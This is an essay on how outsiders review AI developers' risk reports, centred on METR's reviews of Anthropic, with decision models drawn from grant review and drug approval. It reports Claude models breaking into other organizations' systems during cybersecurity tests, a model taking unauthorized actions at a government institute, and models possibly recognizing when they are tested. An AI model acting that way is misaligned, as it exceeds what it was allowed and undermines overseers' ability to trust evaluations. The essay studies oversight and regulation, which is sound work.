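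**The question was poorly framed, and people are bad at answering such questions.** METR cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar questions. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer.

Anthropic's summary miscounted one person's blank answer as a no. If 15 people said no and one left the question blank, reporting 16 noes barely changes the count, but the person who didn't answer may have been the one with doubts. A reader of the summary couldn't know that an answer was missing.

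METR also found a gap in the argument itself. Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up AI research before then, which could also be dangerous.

METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support the "very low" rating, and that it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report alone. It accepted the rating because, since the release, it had tested Opus 4.6 and found the model incapable of research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported using the model to automate any of those fields.

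#### What a reader of the report alone should have concluded

A reader in February should have concluded that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be very low, which is different from concluding that the risk was high.

Another invented example shows how METR could reject the argument and accept the conclusion. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the model can automate research in some important field, and would call the risk "very low" only if that chance were under 1%. The staff survey comes back negative. The reader thinks this would happen 95% of the time if the model lacked the ability, but also 60% of the time if it had the ability, because staff might underestimate it. The chance becomes:

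(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 3.2%

The survey has hardly changed the estimate, and 3.2% isn't "very low" by this reader's standard. The reader then considers three months of failed tests and no public reports of success. If a capable model would produce such a record only 10% of the time, and an incapable one always would, the chance that the model is capable falls to 0.3%. The reader now agrees with Anthropic, almost entirely because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report.

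A regulator who had to decide before release with only the report should therefore have asked for more evidence instead of approving or refusing. An outside team could have run capability tests by then, and only the evidence from months of public use would have been unavailable.

The report's conclusion held up, but that doesn't vindicate the report, because the same flawed survey would probably also have come back negative for a somewhat more dangerous model.

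METR recommended larger surveys with better framing and finer answer choices, along with other measures that would give earlier warning of progress. Anthropic revised the report, but METR found in its updated review that the new version still didn't adequately support the conclusion. By then, Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the February report hadn't covered.

### October and November 2026: the August report

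Anthropic's next risk report described the company's models as of July 15, 2026. Its misalignment section was far more elaborate than in the earlier reports. Anthropic divided the argument into eight main claims, listed four limitations, and included Claude's review of the assessment.

One of the main claims was that the models were "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that was both widespread in their behavior and unknown to Anthropic. Anthropic supported this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a study of how it had trained these models, and its alignment tests. In each of the four, Anthropic called such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

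Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a flaw. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and each piece of evidence halves the odds. Four independent pieces reduce the chance to 1.5%. If all four would fail for the same reason, they count as one piece, and the chance falls only to 11%. Anthropic acknowledged one possible shared flaw, that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

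Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes the review as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

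Of the five reviews, this one comes closest to judging an unreleased system from its documents, because Model 2 was unreleased and the reviewers had only the report. They could check whether the argument made sense, but they had no separate tests of Model 2 to check it against. Their agreement with Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence than METR's agreement in May.

METR had much more evidence for its review of the section on automated research, because Anthropic showed it the private version of the report and extensive other data. In that section, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, although Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning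 threshold.

This disagreement matters because a company sets an early warning threshold to give itself time to prepare before the risk becomes high. If the company realizes months late that it has crossed the threshold, it loses much of that time.

METR's comments had improved the 2025 report before publication, but both reviews of the August report came too late to do the same. They appeared 97 and 113 days after the date the report described. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought even the month between that date and publication was a long time at the current pace of AI development. He also pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, had the authority to request an outside review of the report but hadn't done so.

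### Criticizing a case and building one

METR published two documents on November 5. One is a review of Anthropic's case, and the other is METR's own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

A reviewer can check whether the evidence supports the developer's claims, or build an independent case by deciding what evidence would show how risky the system is and then looking for it. In an independent case, the developer's argument may be useful, but it doesn't determine what the reviewer examines.

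Finding a flaw in a risk report doesn't show how large the risk is. METR's objections to the staff survey would be equally valid whether Opus 4.6 was harmless or extremely dangerous. A reviewer who finds no flaws also has only weak evidence that the system is safe, because a developer can make a sound argument about eight dangers and overlook a ninth.

An independent case gives a regulator an estimate to compare with the developer's. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it would have without AI. This doesn't contradict what Anthropic wrote about July, since the models had improved since then, but it makes it more plausible that Anthropic was close to a doubling in July or already past it.

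For its *Frontier Risk Report*, another independent assessment, METR asked the same question about AI agents at four developers, so it could judge all four developers by one standard instead of grading four different arguments.

Many reviews combine evidence from the developer with the reviewer's own tests. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research. METR received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and it interviewed one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task. METR chose which question to investigate and some of the tests, but most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which could also edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

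Independent cases have drawbacks. METR's October assessment took eleven weeks, while one person can criticize a published argument in a few days. Outsiders can also check that criticism against the argument, but they can't check an independent case if the developer has removed most of the evidence, as METR says Anthropic did in November. A reviewer who builds a case can make the same kinds of mistakes as a developer, so someone else should criticize that case too.

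When time is short, a reviewer could criticize the whole report but build an independent case only for the most important claim. In February, that claim was that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. A regulator would have learned more from a few weeks of testing than from another twenty pages of comments on the survey.

### What later events can test

Only a catastrophe, or a very long time without one, could directly test a risk rating of "very low". But some smaller events have happened since METR's first review, and we can check whether anyone had warned of them.

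#### The higher misalignment rating

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. The new rating doesn't show that the earlier ones were wrong, because it is a judgment rather than an outcome and it covers more capable models.

Earlier documents had suggested that the risk was rising. In April, Anthropic rated Mythos Preview as riskier than its predecessors, though still "very low". METR's confidence in 2025 rested partly on Opus 4's limited abilities, which implied the risk would rise as models improved. But neither Anthropic nor METR had said which ability would justify moving from "very low" to "low", so nobody can say whether the change came at the right time.

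#### The missing safeguard

Anthropic also disclosed in August that a safeguard had been off for some conversations for eleven months without anyone noticing. The company uses a classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content, to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifier didn't run on about 133 million conversations, involving about 50,000 people, that Anthropic collected from contractors who were giving feedback on its models.

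Anthropic's February report didn't cover the contractors' conversations, and METR's reviews covered sabotage and automated research, not weapons. A reader could have agreed with every sentence about the classifier and still not known that it wasn't running everywhere.

Anthropic later searched the stored conversations, checked 62 of the flagged ones by hand, and found none that gave an attacker usable help, so anyone judging the safeguard by its results would have thought it was working. Reviewers should ask for records showing when and where each safeguard ran, because a lack of known misuse could mean either that the safeguard works or that nobody has tried to misuse the system.

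#### The break-ins during tests

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It reported a fourth in September. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic says it had described both problems in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model. But it apparently had not warned about the situation in which they would cause trouble.

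The 2025 sabotage report hadn't covered that situation either, since none of its nine pathways to catastrophe involved a model breaking into an unrelated organization during a test. METR had agreed that low risk on those nine pathways meant low sabotage risk overall. The break-ins don't disprove this, because they weren't catastrophes, but anyone using the list to predict what would go wrong next would have missed them.

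The fourth incident is more awkward for the earlier reviews. It happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that Anthropic and METR both assessed for sabotage risk over the next two months. Neither could take the incident into account because Anthropic didn't find it until August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts in July but missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set while collecting transcripts to show METR.

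METR said in March that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That may still have been true, since the break-in happened in a test before the release, but METR would surely have wanted to know about it. The discovery also fits METR's suspicion that the alignment assessment had missed some misbehavior, although METR was thinking of minor cases.

In October 2025, METR gave its most useful warning when it advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents. It argued that Anthropic's claims that no incidents had occurred would then be more convincing. METR had correctly identified a weakness in the evidence, though it hadn't predicted a break-in.

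Even after an incident is known, people can disagree about what it implies about the model. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked the letter back. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned. A configuration mistake also can't explain a separate incident at the British government's AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access before it took several unauthorized actions.

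Later events would test such reviews better if the reviewers made checkable predictions. In 2025, METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance, and reviewers could also make predictions about break-ins.

### Twenty releases without a catastrophe

A developer might cite 20 model releases without a catastrophe as proof that its methods are safe, but this record only rules out some very high levels of risk. If every release had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, 20 safe releases in a row would be almost impossible. The record doesn't rule out lower levels of risk that would still be alarming.

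Suppose each release has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of 20 safe releases is (1 − p)²⁰. To find the highest rate that is compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

The record is therefore compatible with a catastrophe rate of up to about 14% per release, or one in seven, which is too high to call "very low". The table gives the corresponding limits for longer and shorter records.

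| Releases without a catastrophe | Highest compatible rate per release |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The true rate could be far lower than 14%, but the record isn't enough to establish that. Suppose one reviewer thinks the rate is 1 in 1,000 and another thinks it is 1 in 50. Twenty safe releases would happen 98% of the time if the first reviewer is right and 67% of the time if the second is. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now favor the first by only 59% to 41%, even though the second reviewer's rate is twenty times as high.

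The assumption of a constant rate is also too kind to the developer, because weaker models are a poor guide to the next one.

Smaller incidents are more common than catastrophes, so a record without them could be more informative, but people may not notice them all. The January break-in went unnoticed for seven months at a company that publishes long reports on this kind of risk. If a developer finds only half of the releases that cause a serious incident, 20 releases with none found are compatible with a rate as high as about 28%, compared with 14% if it finds them all.

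Anthropic has since searched much more widely. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is a useful but limited check. By the same formula, a search with no misses in four attempts could still be missing up to 53% of such incidents. Anthropic also already knew what these four looked like, and an unfamiliar kind of incident might be harder to find.

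The absence of an event is stronger evidence when the event had many chances to happen and someone would have noticed it. In May, METR had good reason to take seriously the lack of reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a whole field of research. The model had been public for three months, and anyone who had used it that way would have wanted to say so. Those three months were much weaker evidence about whether the model would do something harmful in a rare situation that its users had never put it in.

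## Deciding when the reviewers may be wrong

A regulator usually has to decide before a system has been in public use for three months, so it needs to know how far to trust its reviewers. Most of the evidence on this comes from reviews of research grants, which differ from safety reviews in several important ways.

### Does the grant record apply?

Grant panels mostly rank proposals, many of them good, while a safety reviewer compares one system with a limit. Luck plays a large part in ranking strong proposals, so the record of grant panels understates how reliable safety reviewers are. Wang cites a study in which the top proposal in a competition would have missed the cutoff 9% to 35% of the time, depending on which two reviewers happened to read it. A rough judgment is often enough to tell which side of a limit a system is on, but not if most systems are close to the limit, which is likely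 when a few developers build similar models.

Reviewers can also ask for tests of an AI system before its release, whereas a grant proposal describes research that nobody has done yet. The grant record therefore understates how reliably reviewers can judge a system when they have good test results, but not when they have only the developer's description.

AI systems change quickly, so the grant record overstates how reliably reviewers can judge them. A reviewer's knowledge of last year's models may not apply to this year's, and the developer may have changed the system since writing the file. The formula for judging Canadian inventions lost much of its accuracy within a few years, and AI changes faster than most inventions.

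The record of past reviews also overstates how reliably experts would judge an unreleased AI system, because developers gain so much from having a system cleared. Grant applicants exaggerate too, but an AI developer may have billions of dollars at stake and controls nearly all the evidence.

Even honest developers are likely to be too optimistic. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked the leaders of newly registered medical trials to predict how their own trials would go. The leaders' predictions were too optimistic, even though they had nothing to gain from overstating their chances.

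| Event | Average forecast | What happened | Trials with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment succeeds on the trial's main measure | 60% | 43% | 104 |
| The trial recruits enough patients | 79% | 43% | 281 |
| The trial finishes on time | 72% | 13% | 536 |

Only 17% of the leaders replied, and the others may have been more realistic. Those who replied could still tell promising trials from unpromising ones fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.76 for the main result. A reviewer could likewise take the ranking of risks in a developer's report fairly seriously but assume that all of them are somewhat higher than reported.

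Safety reviewers will probably be better than grant panels at recognizing an obviously dangerous system, but worse at noticing a danger that the developer has overlooked or played down.

### When to hold a system back

Suppose reviewers read the safety files of 100 systems, of which 5 are dangerous. They flag 70% of the dangerous systems and 20% of the safe ones. Five reviewers might achieve about these rates if every danger left some trace in the file.

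| | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3.5 | 19 | 22.5 | 16% |
| Cleared | 1.5 | 76 | 77.5 | 1.9% |

(The half systems are averages over many such groups.)

A flagged system is eight times as likely to be dangerous as a cleared one, but it is still probably safe. Whether to hold it back depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *D* be the cost of holding a system and *H* the cost of releasing a dangerous one. If the probability of danger is *p*, releasing the system costs *p* × *H* on average, and holding it costs *D*. The regulator should therefore hold the system when:

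p > D / H

Doctors use similar reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who might have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* describes the original version, by Pauker and Kassirer, in which the doctor treats once the disease is likely enough that treatment has a better expected result than no treatment. The article also covers cases in which the probabilities and the stakes are not independent. This matters for AI because a more capable model may be both more likely to be dangerous and able to do more damage. A regulator therefore shouldn't use the same *H* for every system.

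If releasing a dangerous system is 20 times as bad as holding a system, the limit is 1/20, or 5%, and the regulator should hold the flagged systems and release the cleared ones. If it is 100 times as bad, the limit is 1%, and even a cleared system, at 1.9%, is too risky to release based on documents alone.

The total cost for all 100 systems shows how much the review is worth:

| Policy | Cost if H = 20D | Cost if H = 100D |
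|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100D | 500D |
| Hold everything | 100D | 100D |
| Follow the reviewers | 52.5D | 172.5D |

Following the reviewers cuts the loss almost in half in the first case, but in the second it leads to a greater loss than ignoring them and holding everything.

A regulator needs only a rough estimate of *H*. With these reviewers, it should release even flagged systems if *H* is less than about 6 times *D*, hold even cleared ones if *H* is more than about 52 times *D*, and follow the reviewers' judgment in between.

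The answer depends more on the share of all systems that are dangerous. If only 1 in 100 were dangerous, a cleared system would have a 0.4% chance of being dangerous, and the regulator could release it even at *H* = 100*D*. If 20 in 100 were, the chance would be 8.6%, too high for release even at *H* = 20*D*. Nobody knows the share for new AI systems, so a regulator should repeat the calculation with several plausible values and see whether the decision changes.

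### Why more reviewers may not be enough

The simplest response to unreliable reviewers is to hire more of them. In the example with a 1% limit, a larger panel would have to catch 85% of the dangerous systems, without raising more false alarms, before the regulator could release the systems the panel cleared.

That may be impossible from documents. If a fifth of dangerous systems show no sign of the danger in their files, then even if a panel caught all the others, each system it cleared would still have a 1.3% chance of being dangerous. If the panel also never raised a false alarm, the chance would still be slightly above 1%.

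The regulator could require a test instead. Suppose an outside team tests every cleared system, catching 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly failing 10% of the safe ones. Of the 1.5 dangerous systems the reviewers missed, 0.3 would pass, along with 68.4 safe ones. The chance that a released system is dangerous falls to 0.4%, well below the limit. The total cost at *H* = 100*D* is about 61*D*, compared with 100*D* for holding everything, so the tests are worthwhile if each costs less than about half of *D*.

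This assumes that the test and the reviewers don't miss dangerous systems for the same reason. Both could miss a dangerous model if it recognized the developer's tests as well as the outside team's.

### Drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires trials in people before it approves a new drug, however promising the earlier evidence looks. A drug that reaches its first human trial has usually done well in the laboratory and in animals, and its developer has judged it worth a large investment. Most of these drugs still fail. The table gives figures for 2014 to 2023 from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

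| Stage | Main question | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe enough to continue? | 47% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients? | 28% |
| Phase III | Does it work in a large trial? | 55% |
| Application | Does the regulator approve it? | 92% |

Multiplying the four shares gives 6.7%, or about one drug in fifteen. The figure was 10.4% in 2014, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. The decline seems to have stopped more recently, as Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that success rates across the industry were unchanged from the year before.

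Some of these failures are business decisions. Norstella notes that companies drop many drugs because a competitor's is better or reached the market first. But promising evidence often turns out to be wrong. FDA's *22 Case Studies* describes drugs, vaccines and medical devices that did well in phase II but not in phase III. The larger trials failed to confirm that the product worked in 14 cases and that it was safe in one. In the other seven, they confirmed neither. The FDA chose these cases because the phase II and phase III results differed, so they don't show how often this happens.

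Good results at one stage may also be a poor guide to results at the next. Roland found that 75% of drugs that small companies had developed with the help of AI passed phase I, well above the rate for other drugs from similar companies. In phase II, they did no better than the others. The number of drugs was small, but an AI regulator should expect something similar. A model that does very well on a test of refusing dangerous requests may be no less likely than average to cheat on a long task.

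The comparison has limits, because a drug can't recognize that it is in a trial, and an approved drug remains the same molecule for decades, while a developer may replace a model within months. But drug trials take years, and METR needed only ten business days for its own tests of Mythos 5.1, so a regulator that asks for a few weeks of testing requires much less than the FDA does.

The FDA itself has become less demanding. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the number of studies supporting new drug approvals declined steadily from 2016 to 2024. Since 2017, the most common number has been one. Patients may get new drugs sooner as a result, but with less assurance that the drugs work and are safe.

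### Staged release and other conditions

Some dangers appear only when people use a system in ways no tester thought of. In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group of users and expands only if nothing serious goes wrong. Anthropic let only a few customers try Mythos Preview, but a limited release is staged only if someone decides in advance what would allow or prevent expanding it.

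Suppose the first stage reaches 1% of the eventual users, and *H* for a full release is 100*D*. If harm is proportional to the number of users, a dangerous system would do about 1*D* of harm during this stage. If the chance that the system is dangerous is 1.9%, the expected harm is only about 0.02*D*. If the stage exposes half of the dangerous systems, the chance that a system that passes is dangerous falls to just under 1%, and the regulator can allow a wider release.

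Both assumptions can be wrong. A single user might be enough to build a weapon, and a single copy of a model might be enough to sabotage its developer, so limiting the number of users would hardly reduce the harm. A first stage also exposes only problems that show up quickly and that someone is looking for, so it should include the kinds of use that worry the reviewers. A month with friendly customers who use the model to summarize reports gives almost no evidence of how it behaves with access to a company's servers.

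The regulator could also allow a full release on condition that the developer monitors the system and can shut it down. Monitoring can reduce the damage from a dangerous system, though not the chance that the system is dangerous. If the developer would stop the harm after a tenth of it, *H* would fall from 100*D* to 10*D* and the limit would rise from 1% to 10%. The regulator could then allow the release of the cleared systems but not the flagged ones.

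A condition is only useful if someone checks that it is being met. Anthropic's classifier for biological weapons was off for some conversations for eleven months before anyone noticed. Conditions are also nearly useless once a developer has published a model's weights, because other people can then run copies that nobody monitors or can recall.

Drug regulators also use conditional release. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, and the company normally has to confirm the benefit later. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, a 2026 study found that when the FDA expanded the uses of adult cancer drugs based on such signs, it mostly used regular approval instead. An AI regulator should avoid giving full approval on preliminary evidence, because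 it would then lose much of its power to demand better evidence later.

### Who has to prove what

So far, the regulator has estimated the danger itself. It could instead hold back every system until the developer shows that the probability of danger is below the limit, as drug companies must show that their drugs are safe and effective. This makes the most difference when there is little evidence. If 5% of systems are dangerous and the limit is 1%, a developer that provides nothing useful doesn't get clearance, and a missing test result counts against the developer instead of in its favor.

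Putting the burden of proof on the developer also gives the work to the party that can do it most easily, since the developer already has the model, the computers and the staff. But the outside reviewers should still choose the most important tests and the passing scores.

The regulator should refuse a system if the danger is still above the limit after every feasible test, or if a mistake couldn't be reversed. The refusal needn't be permanent. The regulator can refuse one version and name the evidence that would change its decision, such as a monitor that catches at least 95% of attacks written by an outside team. If the regulator doesn't explain the refusal, most of what the reviewers learned is wasted.

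The responses work best together. For the model that would write and run code inside its developer's company, a regulator could first require an outside attack on the monitor. If the attack succeeded, the regulator would refuse that version. If it failed, the regulator could let one team use the model on unimportant projects for a month, and extend that use only if the logs show that staff dealt with every warning on time.

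### Why not draw lots?

Some research funders deal with unreliable reviewers by deciding close calls with a partial lottery. Reviewers first remove the weak proposals, and the funder then draws lots among some or all of the others.

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) has had the option of drawing lots between proposals since 2021, according to its *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*. Panel members score each proposal from 1 to 9, and a statistical model ranks the proposals, allowing for chance and for members reluctant to give high scores. If the money runs out in the middle of a group of equally good proposals, SNSF's *Evaluation procedure* allows the foundation to draw lots within the group or fund none of it.

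The Health Research Council of New Zealand relies on chance much more heavily for its Explorer Grants, which pay up to NZ$150,000 for unconventional health research. In the 2026 round, three assessors who didn't know the applicants' names judged whether each proposal was potentially transformative, workable and likely to advance Māori health. They gave no scores. Under the council's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025), every proposal that a majority of its assessors passed on all three criteria had the same chance of funding. The council put these proposals in random order and offered funding from the top of the list until the money ran out. The University of Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas* (2026) reports that seven projects there received just over $1 million in total.

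A lottery suits proposals that reviewers can't tell apart. The funder loses little quality by choosing at random, panels spend less time arguing over tiny differences, and favoritism has less influence. But choosing at random doesn't pick out better research. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that if a funder knows how its scores relate to quality, some fixed choice is always at least as good on average as any lottery. That's because a lottery's expected result is an average over the choices it might make, and an average can't be higher than the best of them.

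A lottery can help a funder that doesn't know these probabilities and wants to guard against the worst case. Suppose it has one grant and two proposals, and no idea which is better. Tossing a coin gives it a 50% chance of funding the better one, whichever that is, while always picking the first gives it no chance if the second is better.

Lotteries can also bring back the arbitrariness they were meant to remove. In an example from *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026), two proposals are in a lottery for one remaining grant, so each has a 50% chance. If a reviewer gives a third proposal one more point, it joins the draw, and its chance jumps from zero to one in three. In real review data, changing a single score by one point could change a proposal's chance by more than 30 percentage points. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that a proposal's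 chance should rise gradually with its score. For instance, if four proposals compete for two grants, the best might be certain to win, the next two might have chances of 80% and 20%, and the worst none.

Funders should also limit which proposals enter the lottery. In Wang's study of rejected conference papers, those with the best average scores ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than a random selection would have, so even scores below the cutoff contained some information. The Volkswagen Foundation, a German funder that has used lotteries, wants reviewers to check quality first because "the lot is blind to quality."

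A lottery is still unsuitable for deciding which AI systems to approve. Unlike a funder, a regulator can approve as many systems as it likes, so it never has to choose between two that are equally good.

If a system is too close to the limit to call, the regulator can also order another test, which would provide information that a coin toss would not. If a cleared system has a 1.9% chance of being dangerous and *H* is 100*D*, the average loss is 1.9*D* from releasing it, 1*D* from holding it, and about 1.5*D* from tossing a coin, so tossing a coin is worse than holding the system. Random selection is useful for deciding which cleared systems get an extra inspection, because developers then can't predict which ones inspectors will examine.

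### The case against caution

Delaying the release of a safe system deprives people of its benefits. If a medical model would help doctors catch cancers earlier, some patients will die while the regulator waits for another test. Because these patients are hard to identify, the regulator gets less blame for their deaths than for harm caused by a dangerous system, and may become too cautious.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, studied this trade-off for drugs. They estimated how much harm diseases cause in the United States, then calculated how large a chance of approving an ineffective drug a regulator should accept. The usual standard is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, they found the best figure was 27.9%, because patients with a deadly disease and no good treatment have much more to lose by waiting for a drug than by trying it. For prostate cancer,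 which is less deadly, even 2.5% was too lenient.

Their result is a good argument against using one limit for everything, and the *D*/*H* rule already lets the limit vary. A model that fills an urgent medical need has a high *D*, so the regulator should accept more risk from it. A slightly better chatbot has a low *D*, because people can keep using the chatbots they have.

Sometimes the systems already in use are riskier than the new one. If an older model has a 3% chance of being dangerous and a new one has a 1.9% chance, and either would do the same damage, holding back the new model keeps people on the riskier one. The regulator should then compare the two models instead of comparing the new one with a world without AI. This only applies if the new model would replace the old one. If both would stay in use, releasing the new model adds to the risk.

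Strict requirements can also protect established companies. A $5 million test is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could ruin a start-up. A large developer may support such rules for that reason. It can also keep earning money from its existing models while its competitors wait for approval.

Exempting small companies is a poor solution, because a dangerous model does the same damage whoever built it. A regulator should base its requirements on what a system can do and what access it has, so that a small company with a harmless product faces almost no cost. The regulator could fund the tests with a fee on the largest developers' revenue. It should also apply new tests to models already on the market, or established companies will gain an advantage from having released theirs first.

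A developer might respond to a refusal by using the system only inside the company, where outsiders see even less of it. This is a serious objection to rules that cover only public release. METR has proposed that developers work with it to produce and share evidence about their internal use of AI, including what has gone wrong and whether internal agents could do serious harm undetected. A regulator that could demand such evidence would have less reason to fear that a refusal would only hide the danger.

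The hardest objection is that a cautious regulator can get the answer it wants by choosing a large enough *H*. If releasing a dangerous system is a million times as bad as holding one back, the limit is one in a million, and no realistic amount of testing could show that a new model meets it. A developer can argue for release in the same way, by claiming that its model will cure every disease and that each day of delay is a tragedy.

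The rule makes that disagreement visible but can't settle it, because there are no statistics on AI catastrophes comparable to the disease statistics that Montazerhodjat and Lo used. A regulator should publish its estimates of *D* and *H* before the reviewers report, use the same method for every developer, and explain any later change. It should also set itself a deadline for naming the tests it wants, because otherwise a developer could wait months without knowing what it has to prove.
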